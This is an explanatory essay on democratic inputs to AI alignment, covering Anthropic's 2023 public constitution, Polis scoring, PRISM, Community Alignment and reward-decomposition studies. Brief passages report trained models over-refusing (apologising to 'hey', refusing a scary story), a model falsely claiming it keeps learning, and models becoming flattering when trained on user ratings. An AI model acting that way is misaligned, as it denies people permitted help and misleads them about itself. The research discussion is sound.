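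The process produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements on its own and kept 275, about a quarter. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful or irrelevant statements, and rewrote unclear ones where it could. It also removed some clear requests, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because a chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anything. An assistant that can send emails could do so, and people would probably disagree about whether it should.

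### The cut-off of 0.723

Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, which had 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying its estimated agreement rates in the two groups. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70.

The researchers chose their cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, because they hadn't changed the training method and worried that it might fail with a very different kind of document. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution's 58 principles, so they added the public's statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they had 95 ideas. The lowest score included was 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each to reach that score, but 74% in one group was enough if the other gave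 it 98%.

Many statements scored close to the cut-off. The median of 0.70 corresponds to about 84% support in each group, so a statement in the middle of the ranking missed the cut-off by little more than one percentage point. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the public's would have been longer too. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no "true" threshold and mentioned the alternative of keeping every statement and giving the more popular ones more weight in training. This would have avoided a sharp line between 84% and 85%, but it would have been a bigger departure from a method the researchers knew to work.

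They also measured how divided participants were on each statement:

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The index measures how one-sided the votes on a statement were, so a low value can mean that nearly everyone agreed with it or that nearly everyone rejected it. If 80% agree, 5% disagree and 15% pass, the index is 0.25, which was also the median. The researchers concluded that people tended to agree about how a chatbot should behave, although each person had voted on only a fraction of the statements.

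*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The threshold was far above a bare majority, and dividing participants into opinion groups gave the smaller group some protection. But the model would still be trained on a principle even if about 15% of participants disagreed with it or were unsure about it.

### From a statement to a training principle

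One of the seed statements was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Two other statements were that AI should not encourage racism, and that it should not discriminate on race or sexual preference. Three researchers independently looked for overlapping statements, resolved their disagreements, and merged these three statements into one sentence. They then reworded it as an instruction to pick the answer that least expresses or encourages racism, sexism or discrimination.

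The rewording changed a prohibition into a comparison because the grader model in Constitutional AI chooses between two answers. If neither answer is racist, this principle gives the grader no reason to prefer either, and if both are, the grader still has to pick one. Nobody voted on the merged sentence; participants had voted on the three original statements, and many would have seen only one or two of them.

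Merging also removed some of the public's emphasis. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four, whereas Anthropic's own constitution was repetitive and used the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic says its team debated whether keeping the duplicates would have represented majority opinion better, and it isn't sure it chose correctly. The argument for merging is that people often repeated an idea because Polis hadn't shown them the earlier version, so the number of repeats is a poor measure of how much people cared.

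The researchers could have shown participants the finished text and asked whether it still expressed what they meant. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a similar survey. In it, 51 people compared two algorithm-generated constitutions and said which they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI across the United States. Asking both questions is useful because someone may enjoy a blunt assistant but think it a bad default for everyone else. Another 50 people judged individual principles.

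### The public's list and Anthropic's

The final public constitution had 75 principles. The researchers labelled the ideas in it and in Anthropic's constitution by hand, and found that roughly half of them overlapped. The public's put more emphasis on objective, balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on what to avoid.

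Some ideas in Anthropic's constitution did not win enough support to enter the public one. Anthropic's version had three principles against appearing to give medical, legal or financial advice, and four against offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers included a seed statement on each subject, but neither made the final list. They also submitted a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The opinion groups disagreed about both, so the public constitution gives the model no guidance on how to weigh individual freedom against the common good.

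Several of the adopted principles are very vague. Under them, the grader has to choose the response that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or has "the most good qualities". Hardly anyone would vote against these principles, and the grader has to decide what they mean.

### How the trained models behaved

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, using the same data, settings and random seeds for both. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial model of the time. The first attempts gave harmlessness too much weight in training, and one of the resulting models answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses as inappropriate and harmful. The team fixed this by reducing that weight. It doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI, which is discouraging for any community that hopes to do the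 same alone.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness, Elo score (labels conflict) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

For the Elo scores, paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. It's unclear which model had the advantage in the last row, because the paper labels the score "harmfulness" in its table but "harmlessness" in its text. The text is more likely to be right, since raters chose the responses they preferred, and in that case Anthropic's constitution did slightly better. Anthropic reported no significant difference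 in its 2023 announcement.

The clearest difference was in social bias. A test called BBQ describes a situation without the information needed to answer a question about it, then checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public's model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic suggests that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability.

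The public's emphasis on objectivity may also have helped. When the description doesn't settle the question, the unbiased answer is that one can't tell, and a model trained to avoid taking sides might give that answer more often. Anthropic's constitution already had a rule about stereotypes, so the lack of one can't explain the difference. The researchers trained only one final model on each constitution, so they couldn't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. Anthropic called the overall difference small.

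Another test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. The public's model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model for every group from very conservative to very liberal, even though its principles came from a representative sample of Americans. The researchers attribute this to the model declining to give an opinion more often, as principles about impartiality would lead it to do. If they are right, the lower score counts in the model's favour, because people can hold strong political views and still want an assistant that keeps out of politics.

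### Whether the model follows its principles

None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. As a partial substitute, two of the researchers wrote requests that they expected the models to answer differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, which fits the principles about facts. The other model answered that it had no view.

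Other answers show how much the principles leave open to interpretation. The public's model refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. The refusal followed the public's list literally, since one of its principles favours the least scary response. But people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats or of machines taking over, and they might have been surprised that the model refused to write a scary story.

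The researchers also asked both models whether they could learn new things. The public's model answered "Absolutely!" and added that it was continuously learning and becoming smarter. The other model answered, more accurately, that its training had fixed what it knew. The researchers linked the first answer to a principle favouring showing improvement and learning from mistakes. But the same constitution also contains several instructions to answer truthfully. Anthropic had left the model to resolve such conflicts, and it seems to have done so badly in this case.

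In a third case, the researchers asked the model trained on the public's principles whether it agreed that an assistant should avoid giving information without high confidence in it. The answer supported accuracy but added that withholding information because of lower confidence could limit transparency. The researchers counted this as agreement, although the second half of the answer argues against the principle. A model can also agree with a principle when asked about it but fail to follow it in other answers.

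Some principles may have had little influence on training. Both models trained on the same collection of requests, which Anthropic later described as probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those requests. For example, a principle about accessibility would have little effect if none of the requests involved disability. In 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

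The people who voted on the principles never tried the model. Paid workers from another company rated its answers for helpfulness and harm, without reference to the public's principles. A better test would show the voters pairs of answers without saying which model wrote each one, and ask which answer was closer to what they had wanted when they voted.

Anthropic credited this research when it added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, a commercial model released in 2024. That is a modest result from 75 principles, though roughly half of the public's ideas already overlapped with Anthropic's. In 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a longer document, which it now treats as "the final authority" on how Claude should behave.

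### Chain of Alignment

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) uses the principle about "the most good qualities" to show what can go wrong with a vague constitution. Applying this principle requires a value judgement, so the grader makes decisions that the public was supposed to make.

Having the public vote on precise rules causes a different problem. The researchers imagine Alice, who is choosing between replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive but isn't a doctor, so she may prefer a reply that makes survival less likely. Her choice depends on both what she wants and what she expects each reply to do, so two people who want the same thing can appear to disagree because they expect different results. The researchers therefore asked the public to choose objectives and asked experts to work out which rules would achieve them.

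The researchers tried this process on three kinds of mental health requests: general questions, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans used Remesh to discuss what they wanted, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts over two hours, and then about 300 other members of the public voted on them. To pass, an objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group.

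This second requirement resembles group-aware consensus, but it uses the lowest level of support in any group instead of multiplying the levels together. A statement with 85% support in every group therefore scores 0.85 whether there are two groups or ten. The groups are based on characteristics such as age, religion and political party, so the result doesn't depend on how software clusters the votes. A minority that cuts across all these categories could still go unnoticed.

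Overall support for the finished sets of objectives was 96% to 98%, and support in the least supportive groups was 92% to 96%. In an earlier exercise that used a similar process, a complete policy on mental health got 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree about what would work. It may also have risen because the objectives left more questions open. Almost everyone wants a suicidal user to survive, but people can disagree about whether an assistant should keep talking or insist on a helpline, and this method leaves that decision to experts.

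With help from GPT-4, the experts produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request. For each rule and objective, the researchers subtracted the share of experts who thought the rule would hurt from the share who thought it would help. Averaged over the objectives, these differences ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.35. The experts agreed much less about the rules than the public did about the objectives. This may be partly because each set had at least 15 objectives, and a good rule might help with only a few.

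These averages then served as weights for scoring an answer. GPT-4o judged how well the answer followed each relevant rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it. With *sᵣ* for that judgement and *wᵣ* for the weight of rule *r*, the score is:

score = Σ wᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ

An answer that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

Mental health experts rated 65 answers against the objectives, and their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.84. The score would rank an answer that the experts thought served the objectives above one that they thought didn't about 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the score can stand in for expert opinion, at least on a small sample. The public rated none of the answers, so we can only infer its approval of them from its support for the objectives. The researchers proposed using the score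 to train models or check them before release, but they didn't train a model.

### Later models and proposals

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hoped that communities around the world would train models suited to their own cultures, and later set up a platform, Community Models, to help them. Some national projects have since pursued a similar aim, but with a different role for the public.

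*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model whose developers wrote a charter of 11 articles themselves, drawing on values such as neutrality and consensus-building. They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents and found average agreement of 97.3%, excluding people who answered "neutral" or "unsure". With those answers included, about 91% said a chatbot should usually or always follow a given article. For controversial topics, another AI model read the whole charter and rated possible answers from 1 to 9, and the developers used these ratings in training.

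The survey tested a finished charter, and participants could not add articles. The results show that these residents found the charter acceptable, but they don't establish the developers' conclusion that it captures shared Swiss values. Norwegians or Canadians might have approved of "clear, accurate, and useful responses" just as warmly. When residents ranked the articles by importance, facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin, and the article on collective decision-making, one of the more distinctively Swiss, was among the lowest. The article on the limits of professional advice had the least agreement, at 92.6%. A statement on that subject had also received too little support from Americans, so developers may care more about it than the public does.

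*Thomson* (2026) describes a model that uses the Public AI constitution, a project anyone can contribute to. The model's developers chose it over commercial companies' constitutions because they wanted principles open to public scrutiny. Open contribution lets people change the text itself, which the Swiss survey did not, but the contributors are volunteers, so their input can't show what a whole population thinks. The developers do not claim that the model fully adheres to the document.

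In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of writing a constitution once and fixing it at training time. They propose revising it regularly and labelling each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Under this scheme, the two statements about liberty and the common good might both have stayed in the public's constitution as a recorded disagreement. They haven't trained a model this way, but they simulated the process and found that it stayed stable even if half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned people held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. That condition is demanding, since anyone trying to capture the process would presumably start with the committee.

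Researchers have also used the 75 American principles to evaluate other models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour comes closer to the principles when the people who rate its training answers are more representative. They took a public collection of ratings by 1,394 people and used a lottery to select a panel of 145 whose age, religion, education and other characteristics roughly matched those of American adults. They trained one version of a Llama model on the panel's choices and another on everyone's. Further versions used a ready-made US sample of 230 people, or kept all the raters but gave more weight to those the lottery was more likely to select.

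GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total, and then ranked the models' answers. The panel's model came first, beating the model trained on everyone's choices 61.8% of the time and the one from the US sample 57.6%. Reweighting all the raters helped much less, and the resulting model won only 52.0% of comparisons with the unweighted version. The order was the same for models of three sizes.

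Representativeness may not be the whole explanation. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, yet the panel's model matched the American principles better than the model trained on the US sample. The panel's model was also trained on each of its examples about 20 times, compared with twice for the model trained on everyone's choices, because Sana and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training. When they shortened the training to correct for this, the models ranked in the same order, with slightly smaller gaps between them. They drew only one panel, so a second draw would show whether the first panel's result was due to chance. None of these models was trained on the 75 principles. The same 3,000 questions could be put to a model that was, and the original participants could judge a sample of its answers.

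## Can shared preferences be found in people's choices between answers?

In Anthropic's experiment, people voted on principles, but most human feedback in training consists of choices between answers. Judging actual answers avoids the problem of vaguely worded principles. But people's choices don't include their reasons, so a developer who wants to find shared preferences has to look for patterns across thousands of choices.

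### How a choice becomes a vector

A language model can represent an answer, together with the request it responds to, as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Depending on the model, the list may have 2,048 numbers, 4,096 or some other length. Answers with similar content and style tend to have similar embeddings. To record a choice, researchers subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred answer's:

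z = e(preferred) − e(rejected)

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for warmth and one for detail. If the preferred answer is (0.9, 0.3) and the rejected one is (0.2, 0.6), then z is (0.7, −0.3), which means the person chose the warmer, less detailed answer. The numbers in a real embedding aren't labeled, and a quality like warmth may be spread over hundreds of them.

A direction in this space is a list of weights, *w*, one for each number in *z*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, w·z. If the score is positive, the direction predicts the person's choice correctly. In the example, the direction (1, 0), which rewards only warmth, scores 0.7 and predicts correctly, while (0, 1), which rewards only detail, scores −0.3 and predicts incorrectly. The last step of a typical reward model is a single direction, and w·z is the difference between the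 scores the model gives the two answers.

A direction that predicts most people's choices may reflect a preference they share. However, people's choices can only reveal preferences about qualities that differ between the answers. If both answers are equally warm, the first number in *z* is 0, and the choice provides no evidence about whether the person likes warmth.

### PRISM

Two public collections record who made each choice, so researchers can look for differences between people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own requests and rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects, so PRISM contains a lot of material on topics like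 abortion, where one would expect people to disagree.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Alignment with values averaged only 54, and opinions about it varied widely.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who took part and what they talked about. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this variation may be noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

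Kirk and colleagues also found nearly identical requests from different people, including seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Their preferences still differed, so topic doesn't explain all the disagreement. But these participants may not have seen the same answers, which could also explain some of it.

No model was the first choice of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular one had a 45% chance of winning against three others picked at random. The researchers conclude that we shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone. That seems right, but 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance, so the participants shared some tastes.

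### Community Alignment

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They also built a dataset called Community Alignment from 233,319 comparisons made by a separate group of 3,603 paid participants in the same countries. Of these comparisons, 66% were in languages other than English.

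In the survey, each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each. Two of the answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. In most sets of answers, the dimension was one of the two axes of the World Values Survey's map, such as traditional versus secular-rational values.

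Countries are spread widely across that map, but the five countries in this survey had similar preferences overall. Most of the differences were between people in the same country. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were about everyday matters rather than politics. A developer therefore can't assume that a map based on questions about God and abortion will show what people in each country want from a chatbot.

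The survey probably overstates how much individuals differ. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. An average American would have had only five or six choices left to score across both axes. With so few, people would have had quite different scores even if they had all chosen at random. This exclusion also affects another main result, that English answers from 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. Americans usually picked the kind of answer that a model already gives, though perhaps because it was clear rather than because of its values.

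The study's stronger finding is that candidate answers tend to express similar values when developers get them the usual way, by running a model several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four included an answer with traditional values. When the researchers used a single prompt to ask for four answers representing diverse values, 60% did.

To see how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's requests and answers but replaced the participants' choices with those of an AI judge that always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional values. Models trained on these choices barely changed. With more diverse sets of answers, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time. So even if every PRISM participant had wanted more traditional answers, training on their choices would have done little to make the model's answers more traditional.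 A developer could easily mistake the lack of change for agreement with the model's existing values.

### PCA on 550,000 choices

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned about 550,000 choices into difference vectors and applied PCA to them. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models because each component can serve as a small reward model. They tested the first 100 components on new pairs of answers from RewardBench, a general test, and from another test with categories such as humour. For comparison, they trained a single direction on the same data in the usual way.

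These are the results with embeddings from a small Gemma model:

| Test | Trained direction | Best component | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 1st |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 10th and 27th (tied) |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 13th |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 35th |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 10th |

The first component did best overall, while later ones did best on particular qualities. Picking the best of 100 components by their scores on the test itself inflates those scores, especially with only a little over 80 examples per category. But if all 100 had performed at chance, the best would typically have got about 64% right, so luck can't explain the result for humour.

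Luo and colleagues also combined the components to suit a particular category, using five example choices to set each component's weight. Average accuracy across the five categories rose from 71.4% to 90.0%, but 100 random directions combined in the same way reached 84.8%. So with the smaller model, most of the improvement came from having many directions to choose from, whether or not PCA had found them. With a larger Llama model, random directions produced only about a third of the improvement, which is better evidence for PCA.

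In a Polis vote matrix, each row is a person, so the components describe how people differ. Here each row is one choice, with no record of who made it, and some of the labels came from a GPT model. The data therefore can't show that the first component is what everyone wants and the others are what some people want. A component that fits humour shows that answers in the collection often differ in ways related to humour, but it can't show whether people agree about wanting jokes.

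### The argument linking PCA to preferences

Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect principal components to match preferences. They start from the usual aim of training, which is to find the *w* that makes people's choices most probable, with a penalty λ on large weights:

J(w) = average of log σ(w·z) − λ‖w‖²

Here σ(t) is 1 / (1 + e^−t), the formula that turns a gap in scores into a probability. At the best *w*, the slope of J is zero:

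average of (1 − σ(w·z)) z − 2λw = 0

When w·z is small, 1 − σ(w·z) is close to 1/2 + c(w·z) for some constant *c*. The researchers assume that the data are centred, so the average of *z* is zero and the 1/2 drops out. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the difference vectors, this leaves:

Σw = (2λ/c) w

This has the form of the eigenvector equation, which suggests that the trained direction is a principal component. But the paper never gives *c* a value, and calculus shows that it is −1/4. For example, 1 − σ(0.4) is 0.401, and 1/2 − 0.4/4 is 0.4. The equation is therefore:

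Σw = −8λw

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances, so they can't be negative, while −8λ always is. On centred data, the only solution is therefore w = 0, and the argument doesn't establish the top component, or any other direction, as the answer.

Centring causes the trouble, as it did when PCA was used to look for agreement in votes. The average of *z* is the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, which is the most direct evidence of what people's choices have in common. If the average, *m*, is kept, and M is the average of zzᵀ without centring, the solution becomes:

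w = 2(M + 8λI)⁻¹ m

where I is the identity matrix. When the penalty is large, *w* points almost exactly along *m*. The average difference determines the direction, and the principal components only adjust it.

Skipping the centring step in PCA doesn't help much either. If a person had picked the other answer, *z* would become −*z*, but *zz*ᵀ would stay the same. Uncentred PCA therefore captures how the answers differ but not which ones people preferred, and it would find the same components even if people had made every choice by tossing a coin.

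Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the link is approximate and that either end of a component could be the preferred one. Their test results also don't depend on the derivation. The first component may have predicted choices well because the embeddings in the main tests came from reward models, which had already learned to separate good answers from bad ones. The largest difference between answers could easily be the one those models had learned to score. Testing the first component alone, with embeddings from an ordinary language model, would help show whether this explains the result.

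### Separating shared and personal preferences

To find out what people share, researchers need to know who made each choice. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) learns one set of directions for all users and gives each user a personal mix of them. "Low-rank" means that the set is small, perhaps eight directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a few choices might be enough to work out a new user's mix. The weights in a mix can't be negative, which makes it awkward to represent someone who dislikes what another person likes.

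Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allowed negative weights and split each user's weights into two parts:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

In this formula, *r_u* is user *u*'s score for answer *y* to request *x*, and V contains the small set of directions. The weights in *w̄* are the same for everyone, so Vw̄ is the shared direction, and *δ_u* is the difference between user *u*'s weights and *w̄*.

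Suppose V has one direction for evidence and one for jokes, and the shared weights are (1, 0). Answer A scores 0.2 higher than answer B on evidence and 0.6 lower on jokes, so the shared weights alone put A ahead by 0.2. For a user whose personal part is (0, 0.5), A's lead becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the model predicts that this user will pick B, the funnier answer. For a user with (0, −0.5), the lead is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the model predicts A. If users differ like this, removing the personal parts should make the predictions worse.

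Personal parts made almost no difference on Community Alignment. An existing reward model correctly predicted 64% of choices held back from training, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67%. Setting every personal part to zero changed the latter figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Users with at least 250 comparisons each didn't benefit from their personal parts either. When the researchers learned personal parts for 60 new users, accuracy was about one point lower than with the shared direction alone after five comparisons per user, and still no better after 50. Personal parts brought no reliable improvement on PRISM either.

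LoRe fit its training data almost perfectly but was about 61% accurate on Community Alignment, worse than the existing reward model. Its earlier published results looked much better because of a bug in the released code, which formatted preferred answers as ordinary text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. The method could therefore distinguish them by punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

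The researchers tested whether their method could find personal differences by inventing 60 users with known and often opposing tastes. On average, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's direction did. On the real data, the advantage was about zero. When the researchers added an artificial split between two groups to PRISM's embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences even with as little data per person as PRISM has. However, the invented users were easier to predict than real people because they never chose inconsistently and the researchers left out pairs that a user was nearly indifferent between.

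There is some good evidence that the shared direction captures preferences people have in common. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, the direction learned from one half correctly predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, almost as many as the 67.2% predicted by the other half's own direction. But a direction learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, below the existing reward model's 63.6%. What the participants in each collection shared was therefore partly specific to those people, their requests or the answers they saw.

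It is also unclear whether the shared direction represents a value. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for eleven concepts, built from contrasting examples written by a Claude model. The shared direction was slightly aligned with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, but not clearly with safety or values. These labels are also not very reliable. When a different model wrote the examples for repetition, the resulting direction had little in common with the first one and pointed slightly the opposite way.

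### What returning participants preferred

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on people instead of stored choices. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was trained on everyone's PRISM choices, and the third was also trained on the participant's own. The fourth was given a written description of the participant.

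Compared with the ordinary model, participants rated the model trained on everyone's choices 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the personalised model 5.8 points higher. Pooled choices produced about three quarters of the improvement. The extra 1.5 points from personal data were statistically significant but small. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gain, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Using the written description lowered ratings, mainly because the model that used it gave shorter answers.

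Length mattered for the other models too. Among first answers, an extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage of the model trained on everyone's choices more than it reduced the personalised model's. Both trained models were also more flattering than the others, and participants gave flattering conversations higher ratings. A developer who looks for shared preferences in people's choices may therefore find that people have a weakness for flattery, much as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings.

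### Why similar predictions don't prove agreement

People may often want different things even though no useful personal terms were found, since an accuracy of 67% leaves a third of choices unexplained. If two thirds of people preferred one answer in every pair, and a different third dissented each time, a shared direction that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 67% of the time. Personal terms might then add nothing, even though people were divided two to one on every pair.

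Some of the unexplained choices are probably due to people's inconsistency. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with choices between two answers, but it suggests that no method could predict every choice.

Eldagla and colleagues based their main analysis of Community Alignment on 200 people who had made at least 50 comparisons in English. Two thirds of the collection is in other languages, so the result can't show whether speakers of Hindi and French share a direction with those 200 people.

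The method can also detect only linear differences, in which a user likes or dislikes a feature to the same degree everywhere. Suppose one user enjoys jokes in answers about cooking but hates them in answers about illness, and another has the opposite tastes. If the embedding represents all jokes in the same way, each user's feelings cancel out and neither appears to have a view about jokes. The embedding may have lost other differences before the test began, because it came from a reward model that scores answers the same way for everyone. Eldagla and colleagues therefore describe their result as a limit on what their method could recover, not as evidence that individual preferences don't exist.

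Differences between people may be easier to find in written descriptions of their values. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, had a language model infer a written "value profile" from each person's judgements. The profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those judgements that was useful for predicting other judgements. Sorensen also used the profiles to sort people into clusters, which predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups.

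The clusters have a built-in advantage over demographic groups because they come from people's judgements. Still, the result shows that people can differ in predictable ways that age or nationality would miss. This fits the finding that most differences in the Community Alignment survey were between people in the same country, and it supports Polis's practice of forming groups from votes. The result doesn't contradict the one from Reward Basis Decomposition, since Sorensen used a different kind of model and grouped similar people instead of fitting a separate direction for each person.

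### Whether values have few dimensions

An online essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that AI can learn human values only if they have few dimensions. It relies on a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of demonstrations, *m*, that are enough to learn to act almost as well as an expert:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here *k* is the number of features that matter, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the learner has to look. With an error of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and γ at 0.99, a thousand features require about 20 billion demonstrations, while ten require about 120 million. The essay suggests that evolution made human motivation work through a small number of channels, which would make the smaller number realistic.

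The formula gives a sufficient number, but the essay treats it as necessary. A learner might manage with far fewer. The essay also assumes that the relevant features are already known, and finding them may be the hard part.

The essay cites Decomposed Reward Models as evidence because most of the best components were among the first 40. But Luo and colleagues tested only the first 100 of at least 2,048 components, and PCA had ranked them by how much answers differ, not by how much people care about the differences. Predictions also kept improving until about 100 components were used, many more than ten.

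One commenter objected that a model may represent goodness along a single direction, but that direction is useful only because the rest of the model already contains a detailed understanding of goodness. Models probably also have only a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. Another commenter, however, expected fewer than ten components to account for most of the variation in how people judge actions, the first being a general sense of good and bad.

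Even if that guess is right, a small number of dimensions wouldn't mean that people mostly agree. In the example with eight voters, one political dimension accounted for two thirds of the variation, and the voters split evenly between its two ends. Having few dimensions would make people's positions easier to learn, whether or not they agreed.

The essay proposes a useful test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions should improve as a model learns from more comparisons, then level off at around 150 comparisons. Many Community Alignment participants made more than that. But in Eldagla and colleagues' tests, personal data didn't improve predictions, even for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons.

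## Does measured agreement reflect what participants share?

Anthropic concluded from its 2023 vote that participants tended to agree about how a chatbot should behave. That conclusion could be wrong if the voting process made agreement look broader than it was, or if people endorsed the same statements while wanting the chatbot to do different things. Flaws in the voting probably determined which statements narrowly made the list, but they can't easily explain support as high as 85%. Differences in how people understood the statements are the more serious problem, and researchers have measured them much less.

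### Missing votes

After moderation, the experiment's vote matrix had 1,002 rows and 275 columns, or 275,550 cells. Participants cast 38,252 votes, so they filled at most about 14% of the cells. The share is lower if the 38,252 votes include votes on statements that moderators later removed.

Polis calculates a statement's support only from the votes people cast, so blanks make the figure less precise without directly raising or lowering it. Each statement got about 139 votes on average. Even if the voters were a random sample, 85% support among 139 people has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The smaller opinion group probably cast about 49 of those votes, which gives it a margin of about 10 points. A statement with a true score of 0.72 could easily have scored anywhere from 0.62 to 0.83. Many scores were close to the cut-off of 0.723, so which of those statements made the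 list was probably due to chance.

Picking the statements with the highest scores also overstates agreement, because some score high by chance. Polis reduces this error by pulling estimates based on few votes towards one half, but not very strongly. If only five people in each group had voted on a statement and all ten had agreed, it would have scored 6/7 × 6/7 = 0.73 and made the list.

The blanks cause more trouble when the software forms opinion groups. With about 38 votes each, two participants would have voted on only about five of the same statements if the software had chosen statements at random. PCA can use other people's votes to estimate which views go together, but it will still put some people in the wrong group. These errors make the groups look more alike than they really are, which tends to raise the scores of divisive statements. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 57%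 of the smaller group support a statement, so that overall support is 85%. The statement's score is 0.57. If the software had assigned people to groups at random, both groups would have shown about 85% support and the score would have been 0.72.

Small and colleagues acknowledge that comment routing, the system that chooses which statement a person sees next, undermines their correction for missing votes. The correction treats a person's first few votes as a fair sample of their views, but routing tends to show the most divisive statements first. They also found a bug that counted removed statements as ones a person had voted on, which nearly disables the correction when moderators remove many statements. Moderators removed three quarters of the statements in the American experiment, so the bug would have affected its results if it was still in the software in 2023.

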